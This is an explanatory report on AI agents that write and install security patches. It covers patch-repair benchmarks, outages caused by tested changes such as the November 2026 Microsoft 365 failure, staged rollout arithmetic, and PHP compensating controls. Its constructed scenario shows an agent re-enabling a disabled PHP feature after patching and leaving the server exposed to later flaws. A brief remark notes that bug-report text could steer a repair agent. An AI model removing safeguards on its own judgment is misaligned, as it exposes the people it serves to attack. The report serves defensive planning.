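Al-Maamari also argues that small adjustments are unlikely to improve a failed patch, because almost no patches came close to full marks. But the security score depends on a PoC test that a patch either passes or fails, so a failed patch could hardly ever score close to full marks, even if it needed only a small change. Testing whether another attempt would help requires experiments that give the model feedback.

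### Why these error rates can't be ranked

It would be tempting to line up these results and conclude that one system is safer than another. The rates measure different things, however.

| Share wrong | Share of what | Who or what judged the patches | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39–42%, PatchBench's top three | Patches that stopped the original PoC | Fuzzing, output comparison and unit tests | C and C++ flaws with the fix away from the crash |
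| 38–46%, AIxCC baselines | Cases that passed automated checks | Two experts | Mostly planted flaws in C and Java |
| 16–21%, Atlantis and Buttercup in AIxCC | Patches submitted for points | Competition scoring | The same flaws, without supplied PoCs |
| 75%, *Why LLMs Fail* | All patches, including those that did not compile | PoC tests and test suites | Known Java flaws, one prompt |

The similar figures for PatchBench and the AIxCC baselines are a coincidence. The AIxCC patches had already passed functional tests, but the PatchBench patches had only stopped a PoC.

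Atlantis appears in both studies. Its error rate was 16% in the competition and 47% among the patches that stopped the PoC on PatchBench. It used newer, better models on PatchBench, so the higher error rate there is probably due to harder tasks and stricter checks.

The failure rate can also depend on which patches are counted. In *Why LLMs Fail*, 75% of all patches were wrong, compared with 29% of those that compiled and passed the functional tests.

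### People also write incomplete fixes

*SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches were defective. About 7% didn't fully fix the flaw and 5% introduced a new one.

An incomplete fix can go unnoticed for years. plexus-utils, a Java library, unpacks archives into a folder. Before 2016, it would write a file named `../escape.txt` outside that folder. The developers then added a check that the file's full path starts with the folder's path. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the path `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` passes this check because it starts with the same characters, even though it leads to a different folder. The developers fixed this in 2025 by adding a path separator to the comparison.

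Iranmanesh and colleagues demonstrated attacks that still worked after the official fix for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities they studied. The projects later closed 14 of the gaps the researchers had identified. The vulnerabilities were not a random sample, and the researchers looked for gaps with hindsight, so the result doesn't imply that human-written patches fail 40% of the time.

The 12% figure for humans isn't directly comparable to the 40% figure for agents, because released patches have usually gone through review and the agents' patches had not. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same flaws and put both sets of patches through the same review.

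### Testing with more attacks

For Codex on PatchBench, the extra attacks caught 33 of the 81 patches that had stopped the original PoC but later failed validation. The fuzzing took only 20 minutes per flaw, so it improves on repeating one PoC without adding much time.

The method would be slightly harder for a firm to use than it was for the researchers, who had a reference patch and could use it to tell whether a crash came from the flaw in question. Without one, the firm can't tell whether a crash in the patched program comes from an incomplete fix or an unrelated bug, so someone has to investigate.

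AIxCC offers weaker evidence that fuzzing the patched program helps. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems used several PoCs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review the patch. Artiphishell fuzzed for five minutes and had no wrong patches. FuzzingBrain also fuzzed, but only for 25 seconds and only on patches written without a PoC, and most of its submissions were wrong. The systems differed in so many other ways that the effect of fuzzing can't be isolated from the competition results.

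Fuzzers also normally look for crashes, so they would miss the wrong colours in libavif. They need a special test to detect an attack such as the one on plexus-utils, which writes a file to the wrong place without crashing anything.

A patch can also be checked by analysing the code without running it. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) describes tools that rescan the patched program and one, ExtractFix, that uses a constraint solver to check whether the patch satisfies a stated security rule. A solver can cover every input its model of the program allows, which no set of tests can do. But the result depends on the rule. If the rule for mruby required only that the routine at the crash site not read a non-array as an array, the agent's patch would satisfy it.

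### Comparing the program's outputs

Comparing outputs catches patches that stop every known attack but change what the program does. When Shen and colleagues left out this check, the share of tasks counted as solved rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points. The team read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that none properly fixed the flaw, so the check wrongly rejected none of them.

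The reference patch again made the researchers' job easier. A firm fixing a new flaw can compare the patched program only with the vulnerable one. In the simplest case, the order program should calculate the same total for a normal order before and after the patch.

Comparing the patched program's output with the vulnerable program's fails when the vulnerable program already gave wrong results. In mruby, both the old version and the agent's version unpack the wrong array and give the same wrong answer, so the comparison would show no difference. The developers' correct patch would change the answer and look like a regression. A person who knows what the program should do has to decide which differences are intended.

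### Attacking each patch before release

Repair agents often check a patch with the same PoC that they used to write it. P2Patch, the system built by Iranmanesh and colleagues, instead searches for a new attack after every patch:

1. An attacking agent writes a PoC, and the system confirms that it works on the vulnerable program.
2. A patching agent changes the code until the PoC no longer works.
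3. The attacking agent looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program.
4. If it succeeds, the patching agent has to block the new attack too, and the search starts again, for up to four rounds.

A separate program, not the agents, judges success by running each proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) and recording whether it worked, failed or gave no clear result. An unclear result never counts as a blocked attack, because a broken test could otherwise make a bad patch look good. The system also restores any PoC that the patching agent deletes or edits. At the end it repeats all the attacks and runs regression tests, and two people review the patch.

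Iranmanesh and colleagues tested P2Patch with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. In 41 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original proof of concept. It found 68 such attacks in total, but some may have been variations of the same attack, because the system checked only that each one worked and was not just a repeat of an earlier command.

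The researchers tested the final patches against attacks that neither agent had seen. For each vulnerability, they calculated the share of these attacks that the patch blocked, then averaged the shares.

| Method | Attacks that the official fix blocks | Attacks that survive the official fix |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no PoC | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| One PoC, no further attacks | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Full P2Patch | 84.7% | 62.5% |

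The improvement from having a proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) was too small to distinguish from chance. The further attacks improved results more clearly and did not lower the result for any vulnerability. A PoC can make a fix worse by drawing the agent's attention to one attack route. For one Java flaw, the agent with a PoC blocked only the route it showed, whereas the agent without one had repaired several.

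This result counters part of Al-Maamari's argument about failed patches. More attempts help if each one comes with a working attack that shows what the previous patch missed.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the extra attacks. With GLM 5.2, P2Patch blocked 92.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks and 79.5% of those it does not block.

P2Patch costs $2.09 per vulnerability with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt. If 100 of the invented firm's 1,000 findings were flaws in its own code, P2Patch would cost it about $209 instead of $45. If the results carried over, about 75 of those flaws, rather than 64, would get patches that block every test attack a good human fix blocks. The extra $164 is small next to the cost of a break-in, but about 25 flaws would remain wholly or partly unrepaired.

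A search that finds no new attack doesn't prove that none exists. In four runs, the attacking agent still found a new attack in the last permitted round. P2Patch also concentrates on whether attacks still work, and although it runs regression tests, it doesn't systematically compare outputs. It could therefore accept a patch like the 18 that only PatchBench's output comparison caught. A firm would do better to both search for new attacks and compare outputs.

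### Where people still have to review

Human reviewers caught mistakes that P2Patch's automated checks had missed. When P2Patch used GPT-5.6-luna, the reviewers rejected its patches for 26 of the 101 vulnerabilities, even though those patches had blocked the recorded attacks and passed the regression tests. When it used Claude Haiku 4.5, they rejected one.

Review is slow, however. In the AIxCC study, Claude Code's patches cost about $120 to generate and took one person-week to check. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is about 45 minutes for each of the 53 cases. At that rate, checking patches for the invented firm's 100 flaws would take about 75 hours.

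An agent could do some of the checking. *EviRepair* (2026) proposes a reviewing agent that sees the evidence about the flaw, the changed code, and a table listing test results and any claims that nobody could confirm, but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote the patch. Hiding that reasoning should make the reviewer less likely to accept a mistaken explanation. It won't help if both agents misunderstand the program in the same way, as happened with the judge agents that approved verdicts on the wrong software version.

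The firm can reserve most of the 75 hours for patches that are likely to be wrong. A patch deserves a closer look if it changes the crash site when the bad data came from somewhere else, deletes a feature, or rejects more inputs than necessary to stop the attack. Reviewers should also consider whether text in the bug report could have steered the agent towards a bad fix. Careful review can miss faults that appear only in production, so the firm still has to install the patch in stages.

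## Patches that break running systems

A patch can remove a flaw, pass every test and still take down the service it was meant to protect. Tests run the program briefly on a few machines, while the live system has real traffic, other software around it and sometimes different hardware. In November 2026, Microsoft's business e-mail service failed worldwide for almost 24 hours because of a fix that had run on its servers for more than three months without trouble.

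### Why a tested patch can still cause an outage

Sometimes a patch is incompatible with other software on the machine. If it updates the language runtime on the invented firm's order server, but the payment module only works with the old runtime, orders will fail at the last step. A test with a dummy payment module would not reveal the problem. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security warned that emergency patches often go in without full testing and change "runtimes, kernels and network components that everything else depends on".

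Restarting a system to apply a patch can itself cause failures. If an application starts before its database is ready, it may exit and stay down even though both machines work. A restart also activates any setting that someone changed months ago but never tested, so a server may fail to come back up for a reason unrelated to the patch.

Other faults appear only under heavy traffic or on particular hardware. In 2018 Microsoft's multi-factor authentication service failed for 14 hours after a code update. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reveals Causes of Global MFA Outage*, the update caused delays that surfaced only under high load. The delays set off a second fault, which set off a third, older one. The back-end servers ran out of resources and stopped processing requests but still looked healthy in Microsoft's monitoring.

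Redundant machines don't protect against a bad patch if the agent patches them all at once. Suppose two database servers each have a 1% chance of breaking down in a given month. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that both happen in the same month is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a patch stops this type of server from restarting. Installing it on both at the same time makes the chance of losing both 1%, a hundred times higher. The agent should patch one server and check that it handles real work before patching the other.

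### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12–13 November 2026

In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway servers that carry network traffic for Microsoft 365. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, the executive vice president responsible, as saying the update "went through safe deployment" and was rolled out worldwide over several weeks. Nobody observed a problem for more than three months.

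The fix contained a fault that caused lock contention. A lock lets only one part of a program use a shared resource at a time. When too many parts need the same lock, they wait for one another, requests pile up, and the server eventually stops responding. Lamanna said the contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, whereas Microsoft's load tests had tended to use weaker machines with fewer cores. The tests also used different traffic.

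By 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) attributes this to an unrelated issue from the previous day, while El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) attributes it to maintenance. The remaining servers had to carry about 16% more load than usual, and Microsoft had enough spare capacity for that. But Teams, its chat and meeting service, had also just moved from another gateway to this one, which served Exchange Online, its e-mail service. When US traffic reached its daily peak, the servers began to lock up.

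The times below come from El Cronista and from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | An automated system moves Teams traffic to the gateway that serves Exchange Online |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Users start to lose access to their e-mail |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Microsoft establishes that the problem is missing servers rather than a spike in traffic |
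| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers have reversed the July change on part of the capacity |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The active impact ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

A safety mechanism made the failure worse. Microsoft's traffic management redirected requests from unresponsive servers to working ones, and the extra load made those more likely to lock up too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. (El Cronista applies this figure only to North America, while Lamanna's statement refers to Microsoft's fleet.) Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate issue stopped them from working. E-mail was down longest because Exchange Online could not switch to other infrastructure in the same way as Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint.

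The disruption reached more than 70 countries. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that in Britain, hospitals cancelled some operations and some staff went back to paper records. It also cites the consultancy Anderson Economic Group's estimate of about $7 billion in losses. Microsoft found that no business messages were permanently lost, partly because it had extended the period for retrying delivery from 24 to 48 hours.

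Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI as causes. None of these accounts describes the July fix as a security patch. Lamanna called it a fix for the gateway servers, and in an early statement the company attributed the fault to a "network capacity upgrade". The outage therefore shows how a tested change can fail, regardless of its purpose or who installs it.

### Why recovery took almost a day

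Microsoft's engineers started with the wrong diagnosis. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* reports that the company's first updates blamed "elevated load", and that hours later the company said traffic had not risen. Lamanna's later account again included a surge in load. The statements are compatible if users sent no more requests than usual but moving Teams had routed more of those requests through this gateway.

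Staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats during the outage. They struggled to keep track of theories and decisions, according to internal memos described in Reuters' *Microsoft declares ‘Code Red’ after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026). Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage* reports that the memos attributed this to diagnostic data being scattered across separate tracking systems.

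Once engineers had found the fault, they couldn't quickly undo it. Rollback tools usually return a system to its previous version or stop a rollout still under way. This change had reached every region months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old connection-handling code. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it from its failed state, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool.

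Servers also failed again when they came back online. Lamanna wrote that they were "immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic", according to ABC Audio's *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). Microsoft therefore brought them back in large groups, sometimes more than half of a region at a time, and limited the traffic that reached them.

Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planned repairs include changing how it redistributes traffic, dividing the gateway's capacity into partitions and making each failure zone smaller. These changes are meant to limit how far the next undetected fault can spread, but none of them would have found the lock fault in July.

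### Whether hurried patching caused the month's other outages

The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued* counts seven outages between 12 and 17 November, including Microsoft's. The affected organisations gave separate causes, and officials said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Several officials and security specialists nevertheless blamed a shared pressure to rush out patches for flaws that AI had helped find.

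Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, linked the failure of the National Security Agency's classified network to patches for the PHP flaws, which he said had "caused some of these systems to not come back up". Multiple sources gave the same explanation in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The agency mentioned only a degradation during scheduled routine maintenance.

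Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly blamed security patches for trouble at JPMorgan Chase in CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Nov. 22, 2026* (2026). The bank had reported a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, and Apple attributed its own disruption to an internal update.

| Outage | Cause given by the organisation | Cause given by others |
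|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Degradation during scheduled maintenance | Clayton: systems failed to restart after PHP patches |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Bessent: a glitch from security patches |
| Apple | An internal update | No specific claim |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A router installation that flooded the network | CBS News: a hardware problem, unlike the NSA's |

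The two explanations of the NSA outage are compatible, because installing a patch can be scheduled maintenance. But Clayton's dates are imprecise. On 17 November he dated the PHP update to "about 10 days ago", although PHP's maintainers had released the fixes nearly four weeks earlier. The JPMorgan bug could also have come with a patch, but Bessent gave no details that would confirm it.

The FAA's failure, which grounded flights across the US for more than four hours, fits the theory poorly. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview two days later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said a telephone company was retiring an old copper line in El Dorado, Arkansas. When a contractor installed a router for the replacement, data flooded the network. A router in Texas also flooded the network, although the work there had finished weeks earlier. Duffy said the root cause was still under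 investigation.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued for the common explanation of the outages but excluded Microsoft's own. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview on 22 November, he called the outages "at least in substantial part" the "AI ripple effects" of a race to patch. He said organisations are changing old systems so quickly that they have less time to test. He didn't identify a patch behind any particular outage.

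His mechanism is plausible even if the evidence for individual cases is thin. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, which the security firm Qualys put at nearly 20 times the number a year earlier, or about 60. Suppose each fix has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking something important at a given company. The chance that at least one does so is:

60 fixes: 1 − 0.999⁶⁰ = 0.058, or about 6%

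1,200 fixes: 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ = 0.699, or about 70%

The second figure is too high for most companies, because few run every affected product. But it shows how an increase in the number of patches could cause a wave of outages even if their quality stayed the same.

### Flaws found by AI and patches installed by AI

The officials and specialists said that AI had helped people find flaws and that hurried patching had then caused outages. They did not say that AI agents broke these systems, though the phrase "AI ripple effects" could suggest it. AI can also write or install patches, and each of these steps has its own risks.

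No account of the November outages shows that an AI agent's deployment caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage, and a contractor installed the FAA's routers. The statements about the NSA, JPMorgan and Apple don't identify the tools that installed the changes, so they neither rule out an agent nor give evidence of one.

The outages still matter for anyone planning to let an agent install patches, because the agent would face the same faults and could spread them faster. In a memo earlier that month, a Microsoft executive complained that one urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach all servers. For the most urgent security issues, he wanted to get from detection to "safe worldwide deployment in an hour". If the whole hour were divided equally among four stages, each would last 15 minutes, but the fault in the July fix had stayed hidden for months.

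### How large the first group has to be

How well a staged rollout protects the firm depends partly on the size of the first group. Suppose a fault strikes a share *p* of machines, independently of one another. The probability that a first group of *n* machines contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that the fault appears is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the invented firm's 10,000 servers.

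| Share of servers affected | Servers affected if all are patched | Fault appears in first 10 | In first 100 | In first 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 500 | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects a fraction *p* of servers, the first group needs about 3 / *p* machines. For a fault that affects 0.1% of servers, that is 3,000 machines, nearly a third of the firm's servers, but such a fault would break only about ten of them. If failures are independent, a small first group catches disastrous faults almost every time, and the faults it misses mostly do limited damage.

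Monitoring also has to detect the fault. If it detects only half of the failures, *p* in the formula falls by half, and the chance of catching the 0.1% fault with 3,000 servers drops from 95% to about 78%. Some failures also take time to appear. A patch that leaks 50 megabytes of memory a day on a server with 2 gigabytes to spare will bring it down after about 40 days, so watching the first group for one day would not catch the failure.

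The first group of machines to get the patch also has to resemble the rest. Suppose the fault affects only 500 new servers with many cores. A random group of 100 would almost certainly include some of them. If the agent instead picks the 100 oldest servers because they seem least important, it will include none of the affected servers and have no chance of finding the fault. It is safer to include a few machines of every hardware type, operating system version and role.

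### Why the formula fails when load matters

The formula treats *p* as fixed. But when a fault depends on load, *p* can be zero for months and then jump to nearly 100% within hours. Microsoft's first group had in effect grown to include every gateway server, and the fault still did not appear until November.

In a hypothetical example, a firm spreads its orders over ten servers, each of which can normally handle 120 requests a second. A patch introduces a lock fault that freezes any server receiving more than 80 a second.

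| Situation | Total requests a second | Servers in use | Requests per server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal peak | 600 | 10 | 60 | Works |
| Two servers offline | 600 | 8 | 75 | Works |
| Extra traffic | 700 | 10 | 70 | Works |
| Extra traffic and two servers offline | 700 | 8 | 87.5 | Servers freeze |

Neither change does any harm alone, but together they push every server over the limit. When the first server freezes, the other seven receive 100 requests each. Each failure makes the next more likely, and the remaining servers soon freeze as well.

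Adding machines to the first group wouldn't reveal this fault if they all ran at 60 requests a second. The agent could find it with a single patched server by temporarily sending that server 90 requests a second. The other nine would take only about 57 each, so customers would notice little if the patched server froze. The test should copy the worst conditions the firm expects, which are peak traffic with some servers offline, and include both the newest and oldest hardware.

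### When staging is missing or doesn't work

The best-known outage from an update released without staging happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its Falcon software, which runs in the core of Windows. The file contained instructions for detecting attacks and was not a patch. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of Falcon itself, but it sent these detection files to all of them at once. The new file required 21 values and Falcon supplied only 20, so Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines.

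CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it. Many that had could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them by hand. The fault affected such a large share of machines that sending the file to just ten first would almost certainly have exposed it. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its detection updates in stages.

A staging system can also fail. In September 2020 Microsoft prepared an update to Azure Active Directory, the service that signs people in to its products, for a test group with no customers. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that a defect in the deployment system sent the update to every group at once. According to Microsoft's analysis, reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis for this week's big Microsoft 365 login* (2020), only 17% of sign-ins in the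 Americas succeeded before the rate began to recover.

Engineers knew within five minutes that something was wrong, but the automatic rollback failed because the same defect had corrupted the data the rollback relied on. They had to reverse the update by hand. An agent that tells a deployment tool to patch ten servers should therefore check how many the tool has changed.

### What the agent should watch and when it should stop

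The agent should postpone a rollout if servers are missing from the pool, if another team is changing the same system, or if traffic is near its peak. The FAA technicians' union complained that the contractor's routers were being updated in the middle of the day. Duffy replied that such work had been done thousands of times without this result. By the formula above, 3,000 uneventful installations would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.1%, which is worrying when one failure can ground a country's flights.

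During the rollout, the agent needs to measure whether the service works, as well as whether each machine is running. The authentication servers in 2018 looked healthy while they processed nothing. For the order system, useful measures include completed orders, failed payments, response times and the number of waiting requests. Memory use and time spent waiting for locks can give an earlier warning. The agent should compare patched and unpatched servers over the same hours, since a busy evening slows both groups.

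The agent also needs a stopping rule that it can't reinterpret during a rollout. Suppose a server has a 0.1% chance of crashing on any day for reasons unrelated to the patch. Among 100 patched servers, the chance of at least one such crash in a day is 9.5%, so stopping at the first crash would interrupt about one in ten harmless rollouts. Waiting for a second crash would cut this to about one in 200. But if the patch itself crashed 1% of servers, waiting would also lower the chance of catching the fault in the first 100 from 63% to 26%. A sensible compromise is to pause at the first crash, look for the cause, and roll back if there is a second.

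The agent should limit its own repairs. If it removed every unresponsive server from the pool, it could spread a failure the way Microsoft's spread, because each removal would give the remaining servers more work. The order system receives 600 requests a second and each patched server can handle 80, so the system needs at least eight of its ten servers. If a third server fails, the agent should stop removing servers, reduce the incoming traffic and call a person.

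### What makes rollback possible

Stopping a rollout protects the servers that haven't received the patch. Servers that have received it may need to go back to their old software, and whether they can depends largely on how the firm prepared.

To undo a patch, the agent needs a copy of the old version and its settings, and someone should have tested restoring them on a similar machine. Even then, if the patch converted a firm's order database to a new format, the old program may be unable to read it. The firm can avoid this by keeping the data readable by both versions until it is confident in the new one.

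Rollback should also work without the system the agent is changing. During the 2020 outage, locked-out administrators couldn't read Microsoft's updates in its portals, because the portals required the sign-in service that had failed. An agent that logs in through a company's central sign-in system could lose access to the servers it has just broken. It needs a separate emergency access route, with credentials that a person controls.

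Old changes are harder to reverse, partly because newer ones may depend on them. A feature flag, a switch that turns off a piece of code without reinstalling the program, helps only while the old code is still there. The firm should therefore keep a searchable record of every change long after the rollout ends. On 12 November, an agent that looked only at the previous week's changes would have found the move of Teams but missed the July fix.

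An agent undoing a bad patch has to bring back enough servers at once to handle the traffic. Suppose all ten order servers have frozen while customers are sending 700 requests a second, and each server can handle 120. If the agent restores one server to the old version and puts it back alone, that server receives all 700 and fails again. At least six have to return together, since 700 / 6 is about 117, and more if a backlog is waiting. With fewer servers, the agent has to hold back some of the traffic.

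Rolling back a security patch restores the flaw it fixed. If attackers are already exploiting that flaw, the firm may have to choose between a broken server and a vulnerable one, unless a compensating control can block the attack. The agent should have such a control ready before it installs the patch.

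## Compensating controls disturbed or removed

An agent can install the right patch on a healthy server and still leave it easier to attack. Until a patch arrives, and sometimes afterwards, the server depends on compensating controls such as firewall rules. An agent can remove one of these controls, reset it by accident, or rely on it too heavily.

### What each control blocks

IT Brew's *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era* gives firewalls and network segmentation as examples of compensating controls. Firms also disable vulnerable features and monitor their machines for signs of an intruder.

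| Control | What it does | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule | Blocks connections by address, port or protocol | An attack hidden in traffic the firm has to allow, such as web requests to a shop |
| Web-application firewall rule | Inspects web requests and rejects those that match a known attack | A variant that doesn't match the pattern |
| Network segmentation | Divides the network so that each machine can reach only the ones it needs | An attack from a machine in the same segment |
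| Disabled feature | Stops the vulnerable code from running | An attack that reaches the flaw by another route |
| Endpoint monitoring | Watches the programs on a machine and raises an alarm or stops them if they behave suspiciously | Behaviour it doesn't recognise |

Sometimes a compensating control is the only protection available. In August 2026 a video player library from Kaltura had two flaws and no patch, and CERT/CC couldn't reach the company. The Hacker News (2026) reports that administrators were advised to restrict or disable outside access to the vulnerable part of the library.

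A control can also contain the flaw. The network security vendor Check Point reported attacks on its own security gateways through PHP2Shell from 30 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). An agent that patches or restarts a gateway therefore changes the protection of every machine behind it.

### Why agents overlook controls

A finding describes one machine, but many of the controls that protect it are elsewhere. The web-application firewall has its own console, and the network team keeps the segmentation rules. An agent with administrator rights on the invented firm's order server may have no access to either. A feature disabled as a control is easier to find because the setting is on the server, but the configuration file may not include the reason for the change.

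Mike Lyborg of the security company Swimlane suggested that the next bottleneck could be the handoff between the people who assess risk and the people allowed to change a live service (Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Publishes Mitigation Advice for New RCE Flaw*). If the ticket passed between them omits a compensating control, an agent working from that ticket won't know about the control.

A ticket may also name only one of the flaws a control protects against. If the same control covers a second flaw that appears later, the administrator has nothing to change on the server and little reason to update the ticket.

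### One PHP setting and several flaws

PHP's session upload progress feature is an example of how this happens. A session is the data a website keeps about a visitor between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket. While a visitor uploads a file, PHP can record in the session how much has arrived, so that the site can show a progress bar. ilsoftware.it's *PHP, nuova falla RCE PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that the feature is on by default and runs before the website's own code.

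When the PHP team released emergency fixes for PHP2Shell on 21 October, it suggested that administrators who couldn't update immediately turn off session upload progress with `session.upload_progress.enabled=0`. This was a stopgap against CVE-2026-109619, one of the two PHP2Shell flaws. The hosting company OVHcloud called the feature the easiest way to exploit that flaw, but it wasn't the only way.

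Two days later the team announced CVE-2026-115560, which the emergency fixes don't cover. An attacker can exploit it only if three conditions hold:

1. The server's configuration tells PHP to store sessions in one of two formats, `php_binary` or `php_serialize`.
2. The application switches to a third format, `php`, before it opens the session.
3. Upload progress is on.

The team considered this combination so unusual that it left the fix for the next regular release. It told administrators who had already turned the feature off to "keep it in place". *serialize_handler must not be switched for existing sessions* (2015), a bug report from a user called taoguangchen, had already warned about switching formats and discussed upload progress. PHP's bug tracker lists it as a documentation problem with no CVE. None of the 2026 accounts connects that report to this combination.

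The regular release came on 19 November and also fixed CVE-2026-126714, known as phpAfterShell. Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* describes the attack. An outsider sends an upload, and PHP starts to overwrite the visitor's session file. If PHP runs out of memory or time during the write, the file is left with a mix of old and new data. When PHP next opens the session, it can turn that mix into objects the attacker chose, which may let the attacker run code.

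Root.cz says phpAfterShell bypasses the October fixes, while Blaze Media's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to attack* (2026) says the October patch worked and phpAfterShell is a separate vulnerability. Blaze Media's description fits the mechanism better, since CVE-2026-109619 involves memory that PHP has already released, while phpAfterShell involves a half-written file. Either way, a server that received only the October patch is still vulnerable.

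The table shows what turning off upload progress does for these flaws and for one other from the November release.

| Flaw | Date of the fix | Effect of turning off upload progress |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-109619 | 21 October | Closes one route |
| CVE-2026-115560 | 19 November | Removes a condition the attack needs |
| CVE-2026-126714 (phpAfterShell) | 19 November | Lowers the risk |
| CVE-2026-129289 | 19 November | None known; the stopgap is to stop reusing connections between the web server and PHP |

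PHP's notice about the November release said its critical flaws require non-default configuration or uncommon setups. This seems inconsistent with phpAfterShell, which affects PHP's default session storage through a feature that is on by default. An agent shouldn't dismiss phpAfterShell because of the general notice.

### The agent removes a control after patching

The following scenario is constructed. The dates of the PHP releases and advisories are real, but the firm and the agent are invented.

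1. On 21 October an administrator turns off upload progress on the order server. The ticket mentions only CVE-2026-109619.
2. On 22 October the agent installs PHP 8.5.12, restarts PHP and confirms that the server has the fix.
3. Customers have complained that the progress bar is missing. The ticket calls the setting a stopgap, so the agent turns the feature back on and closes the ticket.
4. On 23 October PHP announces CVE-2026-115560. The firm's scanner reports nothing, because it compares version numbers and PHP hasn't yet said which versions are affected.
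5. On 19 November PHP releases version 8.5.13 and the agent installs it.

The complaint is plausible. Root.cz's *PHP má další bezpečnostní chybu, útok ale vyžaduje specifické podmínky* warns that turning the feature off can affect sites that show upload progress. The version numbers were indeed missing, as Cybernews' *Millions of PHP attacks recorded as new unpatched vulnerability discovered* reported at the time.

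If the server stores sessions in files, the agent exposed it to phpAfterShell for 28 days by turning the feature on. If the order program also switches formats, the server was exposed to CVE-2026-115560 too. The firm would probably have escaped harm, since Blaze Media knew of no phpAfterShell attacks by 24 November, but the agent could not have known that in October.

A web-application firewall might not have helped. According to The Vanguard USA, Cloudflare said its rules covered known attempts to exploit CVE-2026-115560 on sites that use the default name for the upload progress field. PHP's official manual page *Session Upload Progress* shows that administrators can change this name. If the firm had changed it, an attack using the new name could have got past the rules.

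A better ticket would have prevented only part of the exposure. Someone could have added CVE-2026-115560 to it on 23 October, but phpAfterShell wasn't public until November. The agent therefore has to consider what a control costs to keep, as well as which known flaws it covers. Suppose four weeks without a progress bar would cost the firm $200 in staff time and lost orders. At the earlier figure of $1,000,000 for a break-in, keeping the feature off is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 0.02 percentage points.

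Other controls should be removed as soon as the patch is installed. One stopgap against the other PHP2Shell flaw, CVE-2026-109618, was to remove PHP's memory limit, because attackers exploited the moment when PHP reached it. Without a limit, a single faulty request can use up the server's memory and bring down the shop. Once PHP is patched, leaving the limit off keeps that risk for little benefit.

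### An update resets a hardened setting

Sometimes the agent removes a control by accident. Suppose the order server runs PHP 8.4 on Debian Linux with upload progress turned off, and the agent upgrades it to PHP 8.5. Debian keeps each PHP version's configuration in a separate folder, so the new version starts with default settings, which turn upload progress back on. The agent checks the version number and places a test order, and both checks pass despite the changed setting.

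Rebuilding a container (a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run) can have the same result. If an administrator changed the setting in the running container but not in the image used to create it, the new container won't have the change. Root.cz recommends rebuilding containers to install the November fixes, which is good advice, but an agent that follows it could lose the setting.

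Microsoft similarly warns that installing a cumulative update for Exchange, its mail server, overwrites customised settings in several configuration files, so administrators have to reapply them.

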